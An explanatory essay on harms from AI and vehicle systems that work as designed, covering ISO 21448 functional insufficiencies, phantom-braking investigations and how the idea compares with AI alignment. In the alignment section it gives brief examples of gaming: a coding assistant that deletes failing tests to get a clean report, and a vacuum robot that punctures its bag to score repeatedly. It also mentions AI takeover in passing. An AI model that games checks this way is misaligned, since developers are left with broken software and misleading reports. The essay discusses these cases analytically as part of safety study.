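# Harms from AI systems that work as designed

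## What it means for a system to cause harm without failing

A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification, or a limit of its technology, that contributes to dangerous behaviour under some condition. The term comes from road-vehicle safety engineering, where engineers needed a name for accidents in which nothing had broken. The international safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives an example. On a highway, a car's automatic emergency braking system classifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, even though the camera and brakes work and the code runs as its programmers wrote it.

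Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers the electronics of road vehicles. In that standard, harm means physical injury to people, such as someone getting hurt when the driver behind runs into the braking car. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the sudden braking in moving traffic, whether or not anybody is following closely. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers try to keep risk from being "unreasonable" rather than bring it to zero. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that a society's moral concepts make unacceptable, so the definition includes a value judgement.

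A hazard can occur many times without causing harm. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas. The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance software rather than emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead, many of them on sunny roads with shadows across the surface. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents and found no collisions. It closed the investigation because it judged the danger to drivers low, but said that doing so did not rule out a safety defect.

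A specification describes what a system should do, such as which objects to detect, at what range, and how hard to brake. The intended functionality is the behavior the specification describes. A fault is a defect, such as a broken sensor or a coding error, that makes the system depart from that behavior.

The emergency brake has no fault when it brakes for a road sign, even though nobody would write that behaviour into a specification. An ISO note defines intended behaviour as what the developer regards as normal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. An image classifier that misidentifies a small fraction of objects is performing as such classifiers do. A car fitted with a new camera of the same design would brake for the same sign.

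### What functional safety assumes

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and ISO 26262 covers it for road vehicles. Engineers list how a function could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard on three scales: how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how well a driver could control the outcome. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously the engineers must guard against hardware failures and design errors. Low-scoring hazards get no level and need only ordinary quality management.

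All this work goes into making the car do what its specification describes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, identify the underlying assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. ISO acknowledges in its newer standard that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

That is a fair assumption for much of a car. An airbag has to respond to violent deceleration, which a sensor can measure directly, and engineers can use decades of crash tests to decide when it should fire. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control because the industry already has trusted ways to design and test them.

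An automatic emergency brake has to determine from radar echoes and pixels whether the shape ahead is a car. Koopman and Widen note that some radar pulses produce no return, sensors have a finite range, objects hide other objects, and noise adds uncertainty to the remaining data. A system that relies on such data will sometimes misinterpret the road even when all its hardware is working correctly.

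Machine learning makes this worse. A colleague can at least compare a programmer's rule for recognising vehicles with the specification, but a learned model derives its own rule from examples, and nobody has a complete description of the scenes it will encounter. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car passing parked vehicles when a pedestrian might step out from behind them. The car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of a pedestrian its sensors cannot detect, and the specification of its world model did not cover hidden road users. The same omission recurs in the learned components as a poorly defined range of inputs.

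Functional safety analysis can miss AI components that cause harm without failing, because it rates components by the risk from malfunction. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that AI components which functional safety leaves to ordinary quality management can still contribute to hazards without any electronic failure.

Harm of this kind has killed people. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the crash investigators' finding that the control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification ("was not designed to") or in the technology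 ("could not").

### Accidents without component failure

The argument that a system can cause harm without failing is older than driver assistance. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) disputes the idea that accidents happen only when a component fails, which Leveson considers one of the most pervasive beliefs in engineering. The book's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been led to believe that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore the leg sensors while the lander was still more than forty metres up.

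According to Leveson, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, however bad the result. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front. We do not conclude that the brakes failed, because the situation demanded more than they were designed to deliver. Reliability and safety are therefore different properties, and a chemical plant can make its product with perfect reliability while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

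This view differed even from that of pessimists such as the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*), but working components can also interact in unsafe ways.

Leveson argues that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the preceding twenty years trace back to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The proposed explanation is that the software engineer depends on someone else's knowledge. For example, an expert on autopilots decides how an autopilot should behave and passes the requirements to an engineer who is not an expert on autopilots. The engineer may have no way of knowing what the expert left out. More careful coding does not help, because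 the code already matches the requirements.

The evidence for "nearly all" is mostly a collection of cases. The hard data Leveson cites come from a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study covers only two spacecraft, and errors caught in testing rather than accidents, so it supports the general direction of the claim better than it supports "nearly all".

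### The standard for cars

ISO's committee on road vehicles turned a related idea into guidance that carmakers could apply. It published the first version, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 as a "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses for documents that are not yet full standards. ISO 21448 replaced it in June 2022 and lists Leveson's book in its bibliography.

The 2022 text of ISO 21448 widened the scope to every level of driving automation, from level 1, where the system shares steering and speed control with a driver, to level 5, where it drives under all conditions without a driver. It also added a clause on monitoring cars in customer use. China's counterpart is GB/T 43267, which *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, places alongside ISO 21448.

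ISO 21448 aims to ensure the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The older ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 keeps this definition but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard no longer requires a malfunction.

ISO gives examples of what can produce such behaviour in a car free of faults. The function may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with variations in sensor input or the environment, or make decisions that surprise the people around it. ISO adds that these factors are especially relevant to systems that use machine learning. The standard leaves faults to ISO 26262 and also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. It does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much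 and no longer watching the road.

Real cases are messier than the road-sign example. In 2024 NHTSA had 1,294 complaints about Honda CR-Vs and Accords whose collision-mitigation system braked without apparent cause; 31 alleged a crash. The agency separately investigated the same problem in the Honda Insight and Passport, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records three alleged crashes among some 295,000 of those vehicles. Honda said some customers might not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. Many owners reported that dealers had called the braking normal operation.

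In a class action over Honda's braking system, the company's lawyer told a federal jury in California that the system was not "perfect" but should not count as defective under industry standards, as Varona (2026) reported in *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*. The jury rejected the owners' contract claims and deadlocked on a consumer-protection claim, according to the Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

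Honda then released a software update in July 2026. Its *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for technicians, attributed the unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later Honda reissued the bulletin, which now described the update as a way "to enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows down and how much. The earlier wording suggests that the update fixed a fault, while the later wording suggests that it changed the intended function. An outsider cannot tell from either version which it was, and the distinction matters not only to engineers.

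### A second vocabulary

People who study the risks of advanced AI tend to start from another concept, alignment, which is the extent to which an AI system pursues the ends its developers and users intended. A misaligned system pursues ends they did not intend. Suppose a company tells a coding assistant to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests that the program fails. The assistant may have been able to fix the program, but it was working towards a clean test report when the company wanted working software. The emergency brake, by contrast, brakes to avoid collisions, as its makers intended, but cannot always tell a sign from a car.

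Dobbe (2022) criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the model's objective function, data and parameters and neglecting how people use the system and what surrounds it. Dobbe's example is predictive policing. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until it satisfies some measure of fairness, but if officers use it in a force that already over-polices certain neighbourhoods, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. No part of the system has broken, and it would be a stretch to blame the harm on a goal of the model's own. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) still finds little work in the AI community on adapting the general techniques of system safety.

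There is a case for borrowing the engineers' category, but there are two obvious obstacles. The first is the definition of harm. ISO 26262 counts physical injury to people, which looks narrow even for cars. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews by stopping to avoid a crash. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference, none of which definitively injured anyone. Much of the harm people fear from a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user gets, involves no physical injury.

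The other obstacle is the specification. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before a car goes on sale. That is optimistic even for public roads. A general-purpose assistant takes requests on almost any subject, so its makers cannot list the situations it will encounter. Leveson observes that without stated or assumed requirements there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. A loose specification also makes the newer category too broad, because one can blame almost any bad outcome on something the specification left out.

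This category was made for cars, and it describes a real class of risk in other AI systems only if harms from recommender systems and AI assistants share a cause with the harm from the braking car. That cause must also be one that engineers can look for and reduce, and that they would miss if they searched only for faults, misaligned goals and malicious users.

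## How a functional insufficiency leads to harm

ISO 21448 describes how a limitation in a car leads to injury as a chain of causes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives a simple example. A car's cruise control uses a radar with a narrow field of view to slow down behind other traffic. On a straight motorway the narrow view does no harm, because the car ahead is in the middle of the beam. On a bend, a slower car in the same lane can stay outside the beam until the gap is short. The system then brakes too late to avoid hitting it.

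### The chain, link by link

The slower car on the bend is the triggering condition, meaning the specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction. It activates the functional insufficiency, which here is the radar's field of view. The radar data then show an empty lane where there is a car. ISO's term for a component's wrong output is an output insufficiency. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, it produces hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The same links fit the emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car:

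| Link | Radar on a bend | Braking for a road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A slower car ahead on a curve | Whatever makes the sign resemble a car, such as its angle or the light |
| Functional insufficiency | Narrow field of view | Inaccurate classification |
| Output insufficiency | No car detected | A car detected where there is none |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes too late | The car brakes hard for no reason |
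| Hazardous event | The car closes in on the slower one | Another driver is following closely |
| Harm | Injuries in the collision | Injuries in the collision |

A hazardous event occurs when a hazard meets a situation in which it can hurt someone. The people involved may still prevent the harm, for instance if the driver behind brakes in time. If that driver is following closely and doesn't react in time, ISO counts both as contributing factors, but the source of the harm is the car's own behaviour.

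*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) sorts the features of a scenario by whether they affect what the sensors pick up, how severe the harm is, or both. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not the force of a collision, a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance without changing the image, and the presence of the obstacle matters for both. Only features that reach the sensors or other inputs can be triggering conditions, so an engineer looking for a camera's triggering conditions can ignore road friction but must include it when estimating the harm.

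The output insufficiency is the easiest link inside the car for an outsider to observe. For *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) watched more than ten hours of public road-test videos and compared the street with the car's display, looking for missing objects, ghost objects and wrong predictions. In one case the software detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but did not predict that the person would cross, and the human driver had to take over. Finding the underlying insufficiency would have required detailed knowledge of the car's hardware and software, which manufacturers seldom share.

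### Specification or technology

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of the distance to the vehicle in front. The car follows too closely, even though the software follows its specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes in the same way.

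The same shortcoming can be an insufficiency of specification or of performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima class a detection range as an insufficiency of specification if the engineers chose it badly for the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose the car needs to detect objects 150 metres ahead. If the engineers specified only 100, they can correct the requirement. If they specified 150 and no available sensor reaches that range in heavy rain, changing the requirement will not help, and they have to slow the car down in heavy rain or keep it off the road.

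With machine learning, correcting a specification also means changing the training data. In the case of the pedestrian hidden behind parked cars, *What's Really Different with AI?* proposes adding hidden areas to the specification of the car's world model and defining how the car should behave near them. One resulting requirement is that the dataset contain labelled examples of hidden areas. Without them, the addition to the specification would have no effect on the model.

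A limit counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Until someone has established that it can, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. This partly answers the worry that the category could cover any bad outcome, because anyone who alleges an insufficiency has to say which condition activates it and what hazardous behaviour follows. They may only be able to do so after an accident, however, since an insufficiency can still be unknown when the car goes on sale.

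ISO also distinguishes single-point functional insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour once something triggers them, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with insufficiencies in other components. A narrow radar can be either, depending on the rest of the car. If radar is the only sensor, its blind spot is single-point. If a camera covers the same stretch of road and the car brakes when either sensor detects something, the blind spot is multiple-point, because a collision requires both sensors to miss the obstacle.

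When either sensor can start the brakes, a missed object is a multiple-point problem because both sensors have to miss it. But a false alarm is a single-point problem, since a ghost object in just one sensor is enough to cause phantom braking. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents these single-sensor false alarms, but it also means that one sensor missing an object is enough to keep the car from braking.

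### What the driver contributes

ISO distinguishes direct from indirect misuse by where the unintended use occurs in the chain of events leading to harm. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver turns on a motorway function in a city, and the car neither detects nor reacts to a stop sign. The driver's action is then a triggering condition, or part of one, as the bend was for the radar.

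Indirect misuse makes the consequences of the car's behaviour worse without changing the behaviour itself. In ISO's example, a driver falls asleep while using a hands-free motorway assistant that has known perception problems and needs constant supervision. If a perception problem makes the car steer wrongly, the sleeping driver cannot correct it. Indirect misuse can also make a crash more severe, as when a passenger unbuckles the seat belt while the car is driving itself.

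Engineers still have responsibility under the standard when a driver falls asleep. Its definition of a functional insufficiency includes an inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect and mitigate it. A driver-monitoring camera can therefore have a functional insufficiency even though it never steers or brakes.

### A highway assistant with two insufficiencies

In an example from ISO, a car has a Level 2 highway assistant, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. A camera inside the car checks that the driver is paying attention. The sensing system has an insufficiency that, under one triggering condition, makes the car follow a wrong trajectory. The camera has a different insufficiency that, under a second triggering condition, prevents the system from noticing an inattentive driver.

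Harm requires both triggering conditions and an inattentive driver. An alert driver would correct the steering. If the driver were distracted but the camera worked, the system could draw the driver's attention back to the road.

To illustrate this protection with invented numbers, suppose the car takes a wrong trajectory once per million kilometres, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, the camera misses 10% of inattention, and 20% of uncorrected cases end in harm. Suppose also that an attentive or alerted driver always corrects the car. Over a billion kilometres, the car takes 1,000 wrong trajectories. The driver is inattentive in 50 of them, the camera misses the inattention in 5 of those 50, and one of the 5 ends in harm. Together, the driver and the camera limit harm to one case per billion kilometres, although neither is especially reliable.

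The multiplication works only if the monitoring camera performs as well during wrong trajectories as it does on average. Suppose low sun triggers both insufficiencies by dazzling the road camera, so that the car loses its lane, and interfering with the monitoring camera, so that it misses 80% of inattentive drivers. The 1,000 wrong trajectories still include 50 with an inattentive driver, but the monitoring camera now misses 40 of these, and 8 end in harm, which is eight times the previous rate.

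An engineer could overlook this even with accurate test results. If low sun accounts for 5% of the driving and the camera misses about 6% of inattention the rest of the time, its average miss rate is still 10%. That average doesn't apply to the wrong trajectories, because they occur in low sun. If only half of them did, the camera's miss rate during wrong trajectories would still be more than four times the original estimate.

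The numbers are invented, but the physical mechanism is plausible. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) explains that direct sun can saturate a camera's pixels, which makes objects harder to tell apart. It also cites earlier research by Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang that found a possible link between the sun's position and delays in handing control back to the driver after a car lost the lane markings. Mazda's owner's manual page *Driver Monitoring Camera* warns that systems using the camera may not operate normally when light from the setting sun falls on the camera or the driver's face. A low sun over the road ahead can shine into a forward-facing camera and onto the driver's face at the same time.

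Adding a second sensor or a second neural network does not guarantee independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports experiments in which networks classified three-dimensional digits from different viewing directions, and concludes that independence cannot be assumed even when the networks use different data. Classifying digits is very different from perceiving traffic, and the paper notes that the results do not carry over directly to sensors as physically different as cameras and radar. Even so, anyone who multiplies the individual error probabilities to estimate the chance of a joint failure should have to show that the errors are independent.

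The standard's own arithmetic is open to this objection. An annex multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the behaviour meets a situation in which it can do harm, that nobody controls the event, and that harm of a certain severity follows. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that each probability in the formula depends only on the link immediately before it. They propose an upper bound that keeps the whole history:

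P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E. If T is low sun, the estimate of whether someone regains control has to use the 80% figure for the camera's performance in low sun, rather than the 10% figure.

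The sum also corrects a separate omission, because the annex counts only one route to an injury that several routes can cause. Putze and colleagues add that the probabilities can depend partly on the car's own software, so a carmaker cannot simply look them up as fixed facts about traffic. For example, a car whose route planner prefers motorways will spend more time behind trucks and so be more exposed to anything that falls off them. The bound Putze and colleagues give holds only if the engineers have identified every route to the harm.

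### Why one missed frame rarely matters

A car's camera takes many pictures every second, and even a good detector misses an object in some of them. Later software can often compensate for these misses. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning come between a laser-based detector and the car's behaviour, so engineers cannot tell from the detector's test results alone which driving scenarios are dangerous.

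Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to ISO's chain by replacing the single wrong output with a sequence of errors. STEAM defines a "hazardous error pattern" as a sequence long or large enough to cause hazardous behaviour, such as failing to detect a stationary car in at least a certain number of frames during the approach. The model has a corresponding concept for the vehicle as a whole, since a brief lapse in braking may also be harmless if the vehicle brakes harder afterwards.

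Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how often braking can be interrupted before a collision becomes possible when a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary one. The plan is for the car to brake gently for 15 seconds and stop five metres short. They divide the 15 seconds into 150 steps and interrupt the braking in some of them, assuming that the car speeds up again during each interruption unless it is already at its maximum speed. If fewer than 19 steps are interrupted, no collision can occur, because the car can compensate by braking harder.

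Beyond that limit, the timing of interruptions matters as much as their total length. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, and so does a single interruption of about 2.4 seconds at the worst moment. To be safe, the method assumes the worst timing for any given total.

They tested the approach on real driving software in a detailed simulator. The software's tracker kept track of an object for nine frames after the detector lost it. Their model predicted that the self-driving car would be safe if the detector missed the stationary car for up to 16 consecutive frames. They ran the simulation 100 times for each number of missed frames. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, but the self-driving car crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27.

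The model was therefore conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed. Lengthening the gap by only four frames took the car from always stopping to never stopping. This threshold does not apply to other cars or speeds. In a similar scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker also drops the object after nine missed frames, but five more are enough to cause a crash.

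Such thresholds help explain why triggering conditions, especially ones that last, matter more than average accuracy. If a detector misses 5% of frames at random, the chance that it will miss a particular run of 24 frames is 0.05^24, which is effectively zero. A detector with the same average could easily miss 24 in a row if its errors cluster around one unusual trailer that stays in view for several seconds.

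Recorded driving data support the idea that most individual errors have little effect. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues used two public datasets to calculate how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. In one recording, a phantom object stayed ahead of a car for 19 seconds. It never required more than moderate braking in any single frame, but over the whole period it would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, when the car was travelling at only about 8.

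The calculation used recordings, so no car braked in response to these errors. The percentages also depend on the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. They say their measures can help engineers pick out errors worth studying but cannot replace tests in which the whole car reacts.

STEAM also departs from ISO on triggering conditions, which ISO asks engineers to identify. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible or necessary with neural networks. A network may miss an object because of the background, or because of noise that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, an engineer might need a second image that differs from the original only in the suspected trigger, which may be impossible to produce. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing driving conditions into groups, for example by weather or type of vehicle, and measuring how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in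 each.

This is a sensible way to estimate risk without explaining every error, but it still requires some knowledge of triggers. If an engineer groups the test data by rain and fog but not by the height of the sun, averaging will hide the problem with the highway assistant. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggers can guide the grouping.

The approach also requires a point in the system where engineers can count errors. The companion method, MoSAFE, works backwards from a crash through the planner and the tracker to the detector, and derives a limit on how often the detector may produce the dangerous pattern. This works when the detector outputs something people can read, such as the distance to the car ahead. In a system made mostly of neural networks, the parts may exchange only internal numerical codes, for which an engineer cannot easily write requirements.

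### A circle in the definitions

The chain depends on the term "hazardous behaviour", which ISO 21448 uses often but never defines. Putze and colleagues criticise this omission, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on finding triggering conditions, also notes it.

The standard's diagrams suggest that hazardous behaviour is behaviour that results from an activated functional insufficiency and may lead to a hazard. But hazards, insufficiencies and triggering conditions are all defined in terms of hazardous behaviour, so the definitions are circular. SOTIF is defined using the same terms, and Putze and colleagues conclude that the standard does not clearly define its own objective.

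The proposed repair starts from harm, which is defined independently. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for writers of safety standards. Hazardous behaviour is then behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. The existing definitions of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies can stay as they are, because they rely on the term "hazardous behaviour", which is now defined.

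Putze and colleagues illustrate the repaired chain with a self-driving car behind a truck that has plates of ice on its roof. The car can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency. It therefore does not increase its distance from the truck, and this inaction is hazardous behaviour. If the ice falls, it may hit the car and injure the passengers.

The same car has an insufficiency of specification because its designers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. When the ice falls, the car may swerve towards a vehicle in the next lane or start to skid. If it then breaks off the manoeuvre to avoid the other vehicle, the ice may still hit it. The passengers can suffer the same injury in two ways, so the risk calculation has to sum over both.

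The circularity is harmless in obvious cases, since no engineer needs a definition to see that braking hard in fast traffic is dangerous. In doubtful cases it leaves the engineer without a starting point, because they cannot call the behaviour hazardous without first finding an insufficiency, and cannot call a limitation an insufficiency without first showing that the behaviour is hazardous. With the repaired version, an engineer can start from the injury and work back.

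The repair still leaves much to judgement, because almost anything a car does, including driving at a normal speed, "can lead to" a hazard in some situation. Somebody has to decide how much braking, and for how long, is too much. ISO addresses this with acceptance criteria, which state what level of risk is tolerable and can include physical limits beyond which a behaviour counts as hazardous.

How widely the repaired definitions apply depends on what counts as harm. Guide 51 includes injury and damage to property or the environment, and someone studying a recommender system could use an even wider definition without changing the rest of the chain. The specification is harder to adapt. As Putze and colleagues observe, the standard treats the intended function and the specified function as the same, although what society demands, what the engineers intend and what they write down can all differ.

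## Telling functional insufficiency apart from faults, misalignment and misuse

Safety engineers and AI researchers sort causes of harm by comparing the behaviour people need from a system, the behaviour its makers specified, and the behaviour it shows. When a system's sensor breaks, its behaviour departs from the specification. A system can also follow its specification exactly and still not do what people need, because the specification left something out.

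*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The passengers may expect the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. The developers have to reconcile these expectations and decide what the car should assume about people who cross outside the markings. It can be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may walk out believing that the car has to stop. A car designed to assume that everyone will wait can hit the child while still meeting its specification.

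Salem and colleagues want developers to write down each assumption and link it to the need behind it, such as a rule in the traffic code. In two example scenarios under German law, this helped them identify insufficiencies of specification. The method cannot remove every gap, because developers must make their assumptions before they know all the conditions in which the car will drive.

AI researchers have a similar scheme, which Ortega and Maini proposed in 2018. According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), the ideal specification is what the designer intended, the design specification is what the designer implements, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves when it runs. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the gap between intention and revealed behaviour with a robot vacuum cleaner whose training rewards it for collecting dirt. The robot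 might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again and again. Its software may have no bugs, and it would score very well by the designer's measure.

The two schemes use "specification" differently. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, the specification includes the training environment, the training algorithm and the reward function, which computes the score that training maximises. A carmaker would call much of this implementation. Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in the wrong place in a reward function. To a car engineer this is a fault, because the code departs from the written requirement. In Ortega and Maini's scheme it is a gap between the ideal and the design specification. Investigators therefore have to agree on which document or piece of code is "the specification" before they compare anything with it. In the table, "specification" means the written requirements.

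| Cause of harm | Does the specification match the need? | Does the behaviour match the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | It may | No, because something is defective |
| Insufficiency of specification | No | It may |
| Performance insufficiency | Not if the specification accepts the technology's limit | Not if the specification demands more than the technology can do |
| Misalignment | It may or may not | It may or may not |
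| Malicious use | It may | It may |

A performance insufficiency can appear in either column. In the earlier detection-range example, a car required to detect objects at 150 metres in heavy rain fails to meet its specification even though every part works, while a car required to detect them at only 100 metres meets its specification but still cannot detect them far enough away. Replacing the sensor with another of the same design would help neither car, though it would fix a car whose sensor was broken. Replacing parts does not reveal a coding error, because every copy of the software contains it, so engineers have to check the code against the requirements.

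The table also shows that these comparisons cannot identify misalignment or malicious use. Both depend on what somebody or something is trying to achieve.

### Trying and succeeding

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The model is a human assistant who makes an honest effort. If the assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks the employer likes them, when the employer really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it is trying to do what the employer wants. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Teaching the assistant more about the world or the employer would improve its work but not make it more aligned.

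If errors of this kind contributed to harm, they would mostly be functional insufficiencies. Christiano adds that alignment becomes hard to discuss when a system has very low capabilities. An automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a sign for a car has no representation of what anyone wants, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was trying to do what they want.

For more capable systems, it makes sense to ask whether the system is trying to do what its operator wants, but the question is hard to answer. Christiano concedes that his definition of alignment is "extremely imprecise" and that nobody knows quite how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI. A system's motive can't be inferred from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise it. Large mistakes also make it harder to distinguish error from misalignment.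 An assistant who once buys apples the employer didn't want has made an error, but one who keeps buying them for a year despite complaints may no longer be trying to do what the employer wants. The employer can't tell which is the case from the apples alone.

Not everyone uses the word as Christiano does. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three meanings in the research literature. Under the first, which they call task reliability, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so every performance insufficiency would be a misalignment. Under the second, which concerns social effects, a recommender system can be misaligned with society while doing what its designers want. Under the third, which concerns AI systems that might take control from people, a system is misaligned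 if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. This third meaning is the closest to the pursuit of ends that nobody intended.

Jha and colleagues also distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence, and show that a remedy for one can worsen the other. Making a language model less prone to state falsehoods reduces harms from incompetence, but researchers who worry about AI takeover may object because it would also make a model with bad goals more effective. The distinction therefore affects what engineers should do next.

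Several schemes for classifying AI risk now allow for harm without bad goals. Google DeepMind divides the severe risks of highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and in 2025 it chose to direct its technical work at misuse and misalignment. Most functional insufficiencies would fall under mistakes. Writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research about how people might lose control of advanced AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call malfunctions that are not misalignment "pure malfunctions". They argue that these could still occasionally occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because they are difficult to rule out in advance. This argument is theoretical and not a finding about real incidents, but it needs few assumptions. Human assistants with good intentions still make mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why an AI with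 good intentions would not.

The word "malfunction" can mislead here because sources use it differently. In ISO 26262, it means a departure from the intended design. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 30 countries, uses it as a heading for both "reliability challenges" and loss of control. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed "product functionality issues" and bias under the same heading. An engineer who read only that heading could easily assume that a robust process for finding faults would deal with all of these problems.

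### AI that does not work

A different literature starts with products that fail at their job. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took a crowdsourced database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed and someone reported harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Because journalists and others compiled the list, the cases are weak evidence of how common each cause is, but they show that a system can do damage in many ways without having any goal of its own.

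Many of the failures labelled engineering failures are functional insufficiencies. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it, after finding in testing that users could, in certain circumstances, switch it off without meaning to. No sensor recognises waves perfectly, which is a performance insufficiency, and the design had no safeguard against an accidental wave, which is a specification insufficiency.

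In a second case, from 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to check whether candidates in British English exams had sent someone else to sit the test. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the UK government began to cancel visas. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because the system was designed far more to catch cheats than to protect people who had not cheated. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure how the company trained the model. If it met a specification that tolerated many false accusations, checking it for faults would have found none.

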